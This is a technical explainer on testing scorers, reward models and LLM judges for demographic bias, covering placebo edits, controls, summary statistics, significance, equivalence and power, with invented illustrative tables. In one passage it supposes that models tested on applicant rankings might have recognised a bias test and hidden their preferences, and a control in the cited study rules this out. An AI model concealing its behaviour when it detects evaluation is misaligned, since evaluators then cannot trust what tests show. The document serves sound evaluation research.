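As with token counts, adjusting the gap can help explain a difference in scores, but it doesn't make the difference fair. Adjusting is most justified when the tester introduced the unfamiliar wording, for example through a clumsy translation rule, and much less justified when the wording is unexpected only because of a stereotype.

For stereotypes about occupations, a tester can avoid perplexity by using sentences in which the expected gender differs. Let p be the scorer's general preference for "she" over "he", and e the bonus for whichever pronoun fits the stereotype. The signed gap, "she" minus "he", is then:

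Clerk sentence: p + e

Chief sentence: p − e

BERTScore's gaps on these two sentences were +31.27 and −20.46, which give p = 5.4 and e = 25.9. BLEURT's were +21.21 and −21.51, which give p = −0.2 and e = 21.4. On these examples, both metrics respond far more to whether the pronoun fits the occupation than to gender in general. The calculation assumes the stereotype is equally strong in both sentences, and these two were chosen as striking cases, so a real test would need many sentences of each kind.

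## Comparing the sensitive edit with harmless edits

Matching candidates on length and fluency only controls for confounds the tester has thought of, and a scorer may react to almost any change of wording. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied scorers that rank CVs by how similar each one's embedding (a vector summarising the text) is to that of the job advertisement. Changing the first name on a top-five CV to suggest another race or gender moved it out of the top five 45.75% of the time on average. That figure may overstate the discrimination, because the rankings were sometimes about as sensitive to a different name from the same group, a few typing errors or the loss of the line breaks.

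Rewording also changes reward models' scores. For *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues had a language model paraphrase prompts along with a better and a worse response to each. A standard reward model then picked the better response 5 to 12 percentage points less often, depending on the type of prompt. Rankings that changed from wrong to right offset some of those that changed from right to wrong, so the total share of changed rankings was probably higher.

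A gap above zero does not by itself show that the group affects the score. To check, the tester can make a placebo edit, a change of similar size that keeps the meaning and leaves the sensitive term alone. If the placebo changes the score as much as the sensitive edit does, the gap may be due only to the scorer's general instability.

### Why every edit is a bundle

Yang and colleagues base their case for placebo edits on treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption in causal inference that every way of delivering a treatment has the same effect. A tester can change a patient's gender by swapping pronouns, replacing "male" with "female" or changing a name. If the output depends on which method the tester chooses, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Yang and colleagues therefore treat every edit as a combined change to the attribute and its wording.

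There is evidence that the choice of cue affects the measured bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped, and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

A tester could respond by limiting the claim to one specific edit, or by showing that the effect is stable across many cues. Yang and colleagues instead estimate how much a harmless edit changes the output and test whether the sensitive edit changes it more. This comparison doesn't fully separate the attribute from its wording. A rare name might change the output more than a placebo made of common words just because it is rare, so the tester still needs the controls for length and frequency.

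### Matching the size of the edit

The procedure has four steps:

1. Count the tokens that the sensitive edit inserts, deletes or replaces, and divide by the number of tokens in the original text.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens. Yang and colleagues aimed to match the share to within half a percentage point and allowed up to 50 attempts.
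3. Run the system under test on the original, the sensitive edit and the paraphrase.
4. For each item, calculate the excess and test whether its average is above zero:

Excess = change(original, sensitive edit) − change(original, paraphrase)

Change can be measured by whether the answer flipped or by the distance between the system's answer probabilities before and after the edit. The distance also captures shifts too small to flip the answer.

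One of the original texts is a 58-token message from a patient who describes herself as "28F". Swapping the gender changes one token, or 1.7% of the text. The matching paraphrase also changes one token, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

The sensitive edit and the harmless edit must be similar in size because larger paraphrases have larger effects. When the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the share of flipped answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase that rewrote half the text would therefore make the swap look harmless.

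A placebo that is too small causes the opposite error. Yang and colleagues also tested an edit that added exclamations and words such as "really" throughout a text. On one question, this edit flipped a large model's answers 10 percentage points more often than adding a single irrelevant sentence did, but only 2 points more often than a paraphrase closer to it in size.

### Results on questions and decisions

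The systems in these experiments answered questions or made decisions, and none was a scorer. On the 919 medical exam questions, the flip rates of 14.9% for gender swaps and 14.1% for paraphrases came from the smaller of two models. The larger model changed its answers less often, 7.4% for gender swaps and 6.0% for paraphrases, but for this model the difference, about 13 questions, was statistically significant.

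Yang and colleagues then reanalysed MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. The dataset contains 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic or needs resources such as laboratory tests. The reanalysis ran 120 tests, covering the three questions, four edits (swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertainty and adding colourful language), two Llama models and five measures of change. In only five tests did the edit's effect differ significantly from that of the matched paraphrase. All five were for colourful language in the smaller model, and none involved gender.

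These 120 tests provide less evidence than 120 independent tests would, because the five measures use the same responses. The smaller model also answered yes to the question about resources for 99 of the 100 original descriptions, so measures that count changed answers had almost none to count.

The same dataset shows why rerunning an unchanged text is a weaker baseline than paraphrasing it. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced more change than repeated runs of the original, but 12 of those 14 produced no more change than the paraphrase on any measure. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but a tester who only reran an LLM judge on the same text could easily mistake a reaction to wording for a reaction to the group.

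A clear gender effect did remain in the biography test. Two Qwen models read 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and chose each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The chosen profession rarely changed, because the models were already nearly certain about most biographies. In the larger model, gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

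The biographies were balanced, with as many swaps from female to male as from male to female. Suppose that becoming female shifts the log-odds by g and that any editing shifts them by e:

Male to female: g + e

Female to male: −g + e

Half the difference: g

Any general effect of editing on the scores therefore cancels out. It could not cancel out in Gao and Wan's captions because every edit changed male wording to female.

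The last reanalysis used 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people. Yang and colleagues compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 variants that differed in gender, race or age. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average. But none of the 14 variants changed the output significantly more than a matched paraphrase.

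A sensitive edit sometimes changes results more than a placebo does. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, inserted "White", "Black" or "standing" at the same place in multiple-choice questions about bias. Averaged over five models, accuracy (measured by F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.025 with "White" and 0.102 with "Black", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". For two of the models, the three words had almost the same effect. A single placebo word is a weak control, but the effect of adding any extra word seems unlikely to explain the result for "Black".

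### A worked pair for a scorer

Suppose a metric scores the candidate "The new manager said that he would visit the office" against the reference "The new manager plans a visit to the office". The sensitive edit changes "he" to "she", one word in ten. The placebo edits should also change one word, so the tester replaces "said" with "stated", "mentioned" or "noted". The reference stays the same throughout.

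With a reference-based metric, the placebo also has to match the sensitive edit in word overlap with the reference. Here the reference contains neither pronoun and none of the four verbs. If it contained "said", replacing that word would lose a match, while replacing "he" would not, and the placebo's effect would look too large. The swapped words should also have equal token counts.

The tester can apply every placebo to both candidates, which might give these invented scores:

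| Verb | "he" | "she" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| said | 0.72 | 0.69 | +0.03 |
| stated | 0.66 | 0.63 | +0.03 |
| mentioned | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| noted | 0.70 | 0.66 | +0.04 |

Changing "he" to "she" in the original sentence changes the score by 0.03. Changing only the verb in the "he" version changes it by 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, an average of 0.033. By the standard of the medical experiments, the sensitive edit has no excess effect. But "he" scores higher than "she" with every verb, and comparing only the sizes of the changes can't detect that pattern. One sentence proves little either way, so a proper test would repeat this over many items.

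For other scorers, the source sentence, prompt or rubric also stays fixed. A language model can write the placebos if it is given the text the candidate responds to. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing LLM judges, gives the editing model the original question along with the answer to rewrite, and uses a separate agent to check edits that require a judgement about meaning. A person can do this check for a few hundred short candidates.

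### Rewriting twice

Some sensitive edits, such as a change of dialect, affect the whole text, which makes it hard to write a placebo of the same size. In the MedPerturb experiments, when the target edit size was more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the tolerance.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers an alternative for reward models. A language model rewrites the response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change the attribute back. The tester compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Any other change the rewriting model tends to make, such as correcting spelling, should then appear in both texts.

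One test of the double rewrite used whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score, and added typing errors only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. Its rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, so a single comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite began with a vowel again but also scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had already corrected the spelling in the first. Across the whole set, the double rewrite correctly estimated an effect near zero, while the other methods' estimates became less accurate as typing errors became more common.

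The method assumes that the rewriting model makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions. This is plausible for spelling corrections but doubtful for dialect, because a model may write natural mainstream English but clumsy African American Language.

### Positive and negative controls

A placebo comparison can also be too strict to detect a real effect. To check for this, Yang and colleagues used a positive control, a change that should clearly alter the output. They swapped the patient's gender as before but asked "Is this patient male?" The swap changed the two models' answers 87% and 96% of the time, while the matched paraphrases changed almost none.

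The negative control was the same question with one year added to the patient's age. This change had no significant effect on the larger model. For the smaller model, the effect was barely significant on one of the five measures, which isn't surprising with that many measures.

Scorers need positive controls even more, because a scorer that ignores content passes any equality test. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found a judge with a milder form of this problem. For each of 493 health conversations, a language model wrote one response meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then graded each response against that criterion. If every verdict were a coin toss, each outcome in the table would occur about 25% of the time.

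| Judge's verdicts | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the response meant to pass, failed the other | 186 | 37.7% |
| The reverse | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

The judge did only slightly better than chance. Another small model wrote the responses, so some may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected the pairs. Stronger judges would probably do better.

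Bagaria and colleagues also kept the response fixed and reversed the criterion, which should reverse the verdict. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% from another. The judge failed 82.4% of the first model's responses under both the criterion and its opposite. If a gender swap left nearly all of such a judge's verdicts unchanged, we would learn very little about its fairness.

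A good positive control is about as small as the sensitive edit. In the manager sentence, changing "visit" to "avoid" reverses the meaning with one word, so the score should fall. In translation, sources that make the person's gender clear serve as positive controls. Inserting a paragraph of nonsense is a weaker control, because a scorer could penalise that and still miss every one-word change.

Negative controls can also stop a tester from reading too much into a tie. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five current models to rank sets of four applications that differed only in the applicants' names, which suggested different races. The models tied all four every time. They also tied every set whose applications differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties had nothing specifically to do with race. Without this control, a tester might have taken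 the ties as fairness, or suspected that the models had recognised a bias test and hidden their preferences.

The same study shows how to find the smallest bias a test can detect. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial differences of known size in some of the rankings and ran their usual analysis. The analysis recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 and 0.19 of a planted 0.25, but it couldn't reliably distinguish planted differences of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. This method checks the calculation but not whether the models read the applications, so it complements controls that change the text.

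### When the sensitive edit doesn't beat the placebo

Paraphrases may change the meaning slightly, in which case part of their effect is legitimate. "Fairly intense" may suggest a different level of pain from "somewhat intense". The problem is greater for scorers, which are meant to detect small differences in quality. If "stated" is a slightly worse word than "said" in the manager sentence, a good scorer should lower the score. Such changes raise the baseline and make the test conservative, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. This makes a result above the baseline more convincing and a null result less convincing.

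A placebo can also be too weak, even when it changes the right number of tokens. A pronoun may matter more to the meaning of a sentence than an adverb, so a score might change more in response to "she" than to "fairly" even if the scorer doesn't treat women worse. Using several placebos that change different kinds of words makes the result less likely to depend on this difference.

A scorer may still be biased even if the sensitive edit changes its scores no more than a harmless edit does. The test may have too few items to detect a difference, or wording and gender may both strongly affect the scores. A CV ranker that lowers candidates' ranks because of line breaks is unreliable, but it is still unacceptable for a woman's name to affect the ranking.

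Whether the sensitive edit consistently moves scores in one direction also matters. In the DiscrimEval reanalysis, all four changes of race raised the log-odds of a yes in both models, by 0.69 to 1.00 in the larger one, but the test ignored direction. This consistency isn't conclusive, because all four comparisons use the same white reference profile, and an oddity in how the models score that profile would affect them all.

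Paraphrases can also shift scores consistently in one direction. Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2, a 2019 model, comparing 28 pairs of demographic groups. The model's probability of denying treatment differed significantly in five pairs. But matched paraphrases shifted that probability significantly in 18 of 28 tests, under the same correction for multiple testing. A tester should therefore report the average signed change for harmless edits as well as for the sensitive edit.

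A sensitive gap smaller than a typical wording effect can still matter if the effects of the placebo changes average out and the gap does not. Suppose wording moves individual scores up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.04, and "she" always lowers the score by 0.03. For one applicant, wording may affect the score more than gender does. Averaged over 400 applicants, the wording effect has a standard deviation of about 0.002, while the women's scores are still 0.03 lower.

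## Calculating bias from score differences

Running the scorer on a set of pairs gives one signed score difference per pair. The tester can summarise these differences in several ways, and the choice can change which scorer looks most biased.

### What each summary measures

| Summary | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed gap | Average of the gaps, keeping their signs | Does the scorer favour one group on average, and by how much? |
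| Mean absolute gap | Average of the gaps, ignoring their signs | How far does a score typically move when the term changes? |
| Standardised effect | Mean signed gap / standard deviation of the gaps | Is the average gap large compared with the variation between pairs? |
| Score ratio | Group A's average score / group B's average score | How large is the difference as a proportion of the score? |
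| Flip rate | Pairs with different verdicts / all pairs | How often does the term change a decision? |
| Win rate | Pairs in which group A scores higher / all pairs | How often does one group come out ahead? |

The average signed gap depends on the order of subtraction. *BERTScore is Unfair* gives four sentences as striking examples of gender bias. BERTScore's gaps, "she" minus "he", are +31.27 for the clerk, +19.11 for a nurse, −20.46 for the chief and −26.56 for a manager. They average only +0.84 because the positive and negative gaps nearly cancel. If the tester instead subtracts the score of the candidate that breaks the stereotype from the score of the one that fits it, all four gaps are positive and average 24.35. This stereotype-signed gap is better for measuring stereotyping, but the ordinary signed gap is better for detecting a general preference for one group.

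A standardised effect has no units, so testers can use it to compare scorers with different scales. But a trivial gap can produce a large effect if the gaps hardly vary, as when "he" always scores between 0.001 and 0.003 higher. Some studies divide the mean gap by the standard deviation of the scores instead of the standard deviation of the gaps. This can give a very different number, so testers should state which one they used.

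Zaranis and colleagues' ratio of feminine to masculine scores works for metrics with positive scores and a meaningful zero, but not for reward models, whose zero point is arbitrary. Scores of 3.0 and 2.0 have a ratio of 1.5, but adding 5 to both reduces it to 1.14 without changing which response the model prefers or by how much. Ratios of log probabilities are also misleading. A log probability of −2.00 is a worse score than −1.92, but dividing the first by the second gives a ratio above 1.

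Flip rates and win rates ignore the size of the score difference. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, measures based on probabilities detected moderate effects reliably, while flip rates detected them little more often than chance. Win rates are still useful when the size of the difference varies between datasets but its direction doesn't. Abdel Magid and colleagues found this pattern with image scorers, where the score differences between races varied but the ranking of the groups was consistent.

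### Signed and absolute gaps in the same data

Sun and colleagues define bias as the mean absolute gap after rescaling each score to a range of 0 to 100:

Bias = (1/N) × Σ |Ŝ(i,1) − Ŝ(i,2)|

N is the number of pairs, and Ŝ(i,1) and Ŝ(i,2) are the rescaled scores of the two candidates in pair i. For gender, they also report the stereotype-signed gap. The last column below, calculated from the other two, shows the percentage of the total score difference that favoured the stereotype. An even balance would be 50%.

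| Metric | Mean absolute gap | Mean stereotype-signed gap | Share of movement favouring the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT (BERT-large) | 27.08 | 7.92 | 65% |
| MoverScore | 13.24 | 1.67 | 56% |
| BARTScore | 9.47 | 3.54 | 69% |
| PRISM | 7.13 | 1.31 | 59% |
| BERTScore | 6.99 | 4.43 | 82% |

MoverScore has the second-largest absolute gap but the fourth-largest stereotype-signed gap. BERTScore ranks last by absolute gap and second by stereotype-signed gap. Its scores change less than MoverScore's when the pronoun changes, but they usually change in the direction of the stereotype.

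Sun and colleagues prefer the absolute gap because opposite errors shouldn't cancel. If a metric gives the stereotypical candidate a higher score in half the pairs and the other candidate a higher score in the rest, the average signed gap could be zero even though the scores in every pair are unequal. The signed gap shouldn't be used alone, because a higher score for one person doesn't help someone else who gets a lower score because of a pronoun.

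Noise alone makes the absolute gap positive. If signed gaps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the mean absolute gap is 10 × √(2/π), or about 8. Adding more pairs doesn't bring this mean closer to zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove a similar result for common measures of how much a model's accuracy differs between groups. Sampling error pushes these measures upward even if the true accuracies are equal. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't reliably fix this, because it produces an interval around a figure that is already too high.

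For a deterministic scorer such as BERTScore, the noise comes from incidental wording, and a placebo comparison can estimate it. With an LLM judge, part of the gap may be due to chance. Suppose a judge's scores for the same text vary between calls with a standard deviation of 5. The gap between two single calls then has a standard deviation of about 7.1 and a mean absolute value of about 5.6, even if the judge is unbiased. The tester can correct for this by using squared gaps, much as Lum and colleagues correct the variance between groups. Chance contributes 5² + 5² = 50 to the average squared gap. If the observed average is 80, about 30 remains, which corresponds to a typical gap of 5.5 points.

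### How rescaling can distort comparisons

Raw scores from different metrics aren't comparable, so Sun and colleagues rescale them with this formula:

Ŝ = 100 × (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min)

S_min and S_max are the metric's lowest and highest scores on the dataset. Every gap is therefore divided by a range that depends on just two candidates. Suppose two scorers give identical scores except that scorer B gives one odd candidate 0.30, while scorer A gives it 0.80:

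| Scorer | Raw gap | Lowest score | Highest score | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.9 |

Scorer B now looks less than a third as biased as scorer A, although it treats the groups the same way A does. Sun and colleagues also rescale separately for each sensitive attribute, so the same problem affects comparisons between attributes, such as between a metric's race gap and its age gap.

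A more meaningful yardstick is the difference between a good candidate and a bad one:

Relative gap = mean gap / (average score of good candidates − average score of bad candidates)

For the clerk sentence, a bad candidate could end "because she sold a desk", with a matching version for "he". If a scorer's gender gap is 0.02 and its good candidates score 0.10 higher than its bad ones, the relative gap is 20%. If the gender gap is the same but good candidates score only 0.04 higher, the relative gap is 50%, so changing the pronoun shifts the score half as much as getting the meaning wrong. The relative gap depends on how bad the bad candidates are, so every scorer in the comparison should be tested on the same ones. It also becomes unstable if a scorer hardly separates good from bad, although that is a serious fault in itself.

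Reward model scores don't need rescaling for comparisons under one prompt, because the score difference already translates into a probability of being preferred. Standardised effects and win rates never need rescaling, because stretching or shrinking the scale doesn't change them.

### Testing the average gap

The tester should choose the summary statistic, the direction of the gap and the statistical test before seeing any scores. For example, before running any models, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) published in *Qistas* the hypotheses, exclusion rules and tests for a planned study of how language models treat Iraq's regional and religious groups.

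The usual first test is the paired t-test:

t = mean signed gap / (standard deviation of the gaps / √n)

The denominator is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the mean, and n is the number of pairs. If there are reasonably many pairs, a t above about 2 or below about −2 is significant at the 5% level.

Estimating bias from the score gaps within pairs is much more precise than comparing the two groups' averages as if the texts were unrelated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same point about comparing two models on the same questions. Suppose the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20, and the correlation between the two versions' scores is 0.875. The gaps then have a standard deviation of 10. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 1.0 for the paired analysis and 2.8 for the unpaired one.

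A few extreme gaps can dominate a t-test on a small set. The signed-rank test reduces their influence by using the rank of each gap's size instead of the size itself. A permutation test is another option. If the sensitive term makes no difference, each gap should be as likely to be positive as negative. The tester therefore flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the average gap is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

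For yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose verdicts differ and tests whether they split evenly between the two directions. Side-by-side comparisons with ties need similar care. For example, Alseelawi and Aljumaily use questions that offer two people and a "cannot be determined" option. A model that always picks a person at random will make the stereotypical choice half the time, so comparing its rate with one-third would wrongly suggest bias. They use only the answers that name a person, compare the stereotypical share with one-half, and report separately how often the model chose anyone. A tester can treat wins and ties the same way.

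The tester should also report a confidence interval, roughly the mean gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Sun and colleagues don't give standard deviations for their gender gaps, but the signed and absolute averages allow a rough estimate if the gaps are close to normally distributed. For MoverScore, the standard deviation would be about 16.5 and the interval for the stereotype-signed gap about 0.0 to 3.3. For BERTScore, they would be about 7.5 and 3.7 to 5.2. MoverScore's scores differ more within pairs, but the evidence that the differences follow stereotypes is much weaker.

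### Templates, multiple groups and repeated calls

Those intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 396 pairs were independent, when in fact the same occupations recur across the sentences. The problem is worse when the tester fills one template with many names. If a template happens to favour "she", every pair built from it will tend to show the same gap.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter:

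Effective number of pairs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of pairs per template and ρ is the correlation between gaps from the same template. If a tester makes 396 pairs by putting 18 pairs of names into each of 22 templates, and ρ is 0.3, the set estimates the average gap about as precisely as 65 independent pairs would.

The tester can calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each template, or use a bootstrap that resamples whole templates. Miller found that clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to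 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that handles pairing, clustering and corrections for multiple tests.

Testing many groups raises the chance of a false positive. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is about 26%. Holm's procedure corrects for this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose the six p-values are 0.004, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030, 0.20 and 0.60. Four are below 0.05, but only the first two pass, because the third, 0.020, is above its threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

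Reporting only the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups can also exaggerate bias. If ten groups have the same true average and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the highest and lowest estimates will still differ by about 3 points on average. Lum and colleagues show that small groups make this exaggeration worse, which matters when a tester divides people by race, gender and age at once.

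LLM judges also need repeated calls. The tester should average the calls for each candidate before calculating the gap, so that each pair still counts once. Making ten calls per candidate for 100 pairs makes the 100 gaps more precise, but it doesn't produce 1,000 independent gaps. In one of Miller's worked examples, which has 198 right-or-wrong questions, going from one call per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Further calls help less and less, because they don't reduce the variation between questions. Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to ask each question three times and then repeat the whole study. They will count a hypothesis as supported for a model only if the test is significant in both runs.

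### Showing that a gap is negligible

A non-significant result doesn't show that a scorer is fair, since the test may simply have been too small. To claim that there is no meaningful average bias, the tester needs an equivalence test. This starts with a margin δ, the smallest gap that would matter, and tries to reject two hypotheses:

Mean gap ≤ −δ

Mean gap ≥ +δ

Rejecting both at the 5% level is the same as finding that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ. Suppose the mean signed gap is 0.5, the standard deviation is 10 and the margin is 2:

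| Pairs | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 396 | −0.3 to 1.3 | The average gap is smaller than the margin |
| 62 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Inconclusive |

An ordinary t-test would find no significant gap in either case, but only the larger set supports a claim of equivalence.

A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. *NOLLI* (2026) tests language models on puzzles in English and Korean. Four models showed a significant difference in performance between the two languages, but it was never more than 4.8 percentage points, well within the study's 10-point margin for equivalence. The paper calls these results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

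The result depends on the margin, so the tester should set it in advance. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares designs for language models, found that five of ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten with a margin of 0.03. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points because the gaps between its better and worse groups of models were 30 to 48 points. It also repeats the tests with margins of 3 and 7 percentage points.

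*Relative Bias* (2025) instead bases the margin on how much a set of comparison models differ from one another. This is practical for finding an unusual model but is a poor standard of fairness, because if the comparison models are all biased to a similar degree, a new model with the same bias will pass. For a scorer, a better margin seems to be either a small fraction of the score difference between good and bad candidates or the smallest gap that would change a decision.

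Even a convincing equivalence result applies only to the summary statistic tested. BERTScore's average "she" minus "he" gap on the four example sentences is only 0.84, so a large set of similar sentences could easily pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2. The tester should therefore also test the stereotype-signed gap and report the absolute gap alongside both.

### How many pairs a test needs

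Power is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, for which the smallest detectable mean signed gap is approximately:

Detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of the gaps / √n

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the six datasets in Sun and colleagues' study could detect these gaps:

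| Attribute | Pairs | Detectable mean signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 396 | 1.4 |
| Race | 179 | 2.1 |
| Socioeconomic status | 130 | 2.5 |
| Religion | 105 | 2.7 |
| Age | 71 | 3.3 |
| Physical appearance | 62 | 3.6 |

A non-significant result for physical appearance would therefore be much weaker evidence of fairness than one for gender. The real standard deviations differ between metrics and attributes, so a tester should estimate them from a small pilot. Clustering also raises the smallest detectable gap, which would be about 3.5 for 396 pairs made from 22 templates of 18 pairs each.

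Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many pairs. With a standard deviation of 10, detecting a gap of 2 takes about 196 pairs, and detecting a gap of 1 takes about 785. If the true gap is zero, a tester needs about 215 pairs for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, meaning that the gap lies within a margin of 2.

Yes-or-no verdicts provide less information, because only the pairs whose verdicts differ count. Alseelawi and Aljumaily calculated the power of their test of whether models refuse requests about one group more often than another. With 30 pairs, and different outcomes in 30% of them, the test could reliably detect only a split of about 91 to 9 among the differing pairs. They raised the number of pairs to 50, but the split would still have to be about 84 to 16. Detecting a 3-to-1 split would require about 30 differing pairs.

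Small tests also overestimate the gaps they find. With 62 pairs and a standard deviation of 10, the observed gap must be at least 2.5 points to be significant. If the true gap is 1 point, every significant result will overstate the gap by a factor of at least 2.5, and a few will have the wrong sign.

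## Whether test results carry over to real use

Even a precisely measured score gap describes only the pairs in the test. In practice, developers run the scorer on longer and messier texts, many of them written by machines, and use the scores to filter data, rank outputs or train a model. The effect on the filtered data, the rankings or the trained model can be much larger or smaller than the gap in the test, or in the opposite direction.

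### Matched pairs and ordinary text

Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, showed that matched pairs can suggest a fault that hardly ever occurs. They gave English-to-German translation systems a correct translation and an altered one, and checked which one each system assigned the higher probability. Some alterations were mistakes that such systems make, such as leaving out a clause. Others were implausible, such as replacing a random noun with "Ding" ("thing"), and the systems very rarely made them when producing their own translations.

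The table shows how often small systems, trained to imitate larger ones, preferred the altered version:

| Alteration | Pairs from human translations | Pairs from machine translations |
|---|---|---|
| Noun replaced with "Ding" (implausible) | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Wrong genitive after a preposition (implausible) | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Negative prefix left out | 21.7% | 6.1% |
| Clause left out | 28.7% | 13.7% |

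A tester who used only the human translations might wrongly conclude that these systems often write incorrect genitives. This is probably because human translations are unlike anything the systems would write. On average, the systems gave their own best translation a log probability per token about 2.5 to 2.8 higher than the higher-scoring version in each human pair. With machine translations, the difference was only 0.7 to 1.1.

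Vamvas and Sennrich therefore recommend building pairs from machine-generated text to learn how a system normally behaves. They had four commercial systems translate the same sources, then made the same alterations to the translations. Human-written pairs are still useful for testing how a model handles unusual input.

This advice applies only partly to scorers. Choosing between two texts is unusual for a translation system, which normally writes them, but scoring texts is a scorer's normal job. However, the test texts can still differ from those in real use, because most of the pairs in scorer tests come from professional translators or hand-written sentences. This difference can affect the result. For example, CometKiwi 23 XXL's errors shifted towards feminine sources when machine translations replaced the professional ones. It is better to collect outputs from the systems the scorer will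 grade and edit the sensitive term in those. If the systems mostly write "he", the tester should look for enough originals with "she" to balance the direction of the edits.

### Short bias tests and realistic tasks

Most of the evidence on whether short tests predict behaviour in realistic tasks comes from studies of language models that write or make decisions. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) used a standard test that gives a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and compares how likely male and female words are to come next. They then had nine models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners, using the same 40 occupations. They calculated the same three measures of gender bias for every task.

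The short test had no significant correlation with the longer tasks, and the longer tasks largely failed to predict each other. With only nine models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. In an earlier version of the study, by Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), the middle of three sizes of Llama 2 looked least biased on all three short measures but was least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on longer tasks. Picking a model at random would identify the least biased one in three of the nine, on average.

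*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* reports similar disagreement between tests of newer models. Eight of its ten tests detected gender bias about occupations, but their rankings of the models agreed at only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. The direction of bias also depended on the test format. Models mostly favoured women when forced to choose between equal job candidates, but their freely written text tended to follow male stereotypes.

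The paper suggests that the tests measure different things, because adding six weaker models made several tests more reliable but did not make them agree. This is plausible, but each test had only 12 to 40 questions, and most gave rankings that were barely reproducible. Even if two tests measured exactly the same thing, reliabilities of 0.57 and 0.11 would limit their expected correlation to about 0.25. The change in direction between formats is better evidence that the tests measure different things than their low agreement is.

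In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight recent models to guess the social status behind Chilean surnames. Seven gave elite surnames a significantly higher probability of high status than common ones, by up to 62 percentage points. The models then made the kind of decision an LLM judge might make, scoring invented applicants for jobs, academic places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed. For five models, the effect of an elite surname was demonstrably smaller than 0.10 standard deviations. The other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names either.

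The correlation between a model's associations and its decisions was 0.20, far from significant. However, nearly all the decision effects were close to zero, so there was little for the associations to predict. The main set of profiles also came with explicit weights for the applicants' qualifications, which may have limited how much a surname could matter. A judge with a vaguer rubric might behave differently. The decision test also used pairs, so the study supports testing the decision of interest directly but isn't evidence against paired tests.

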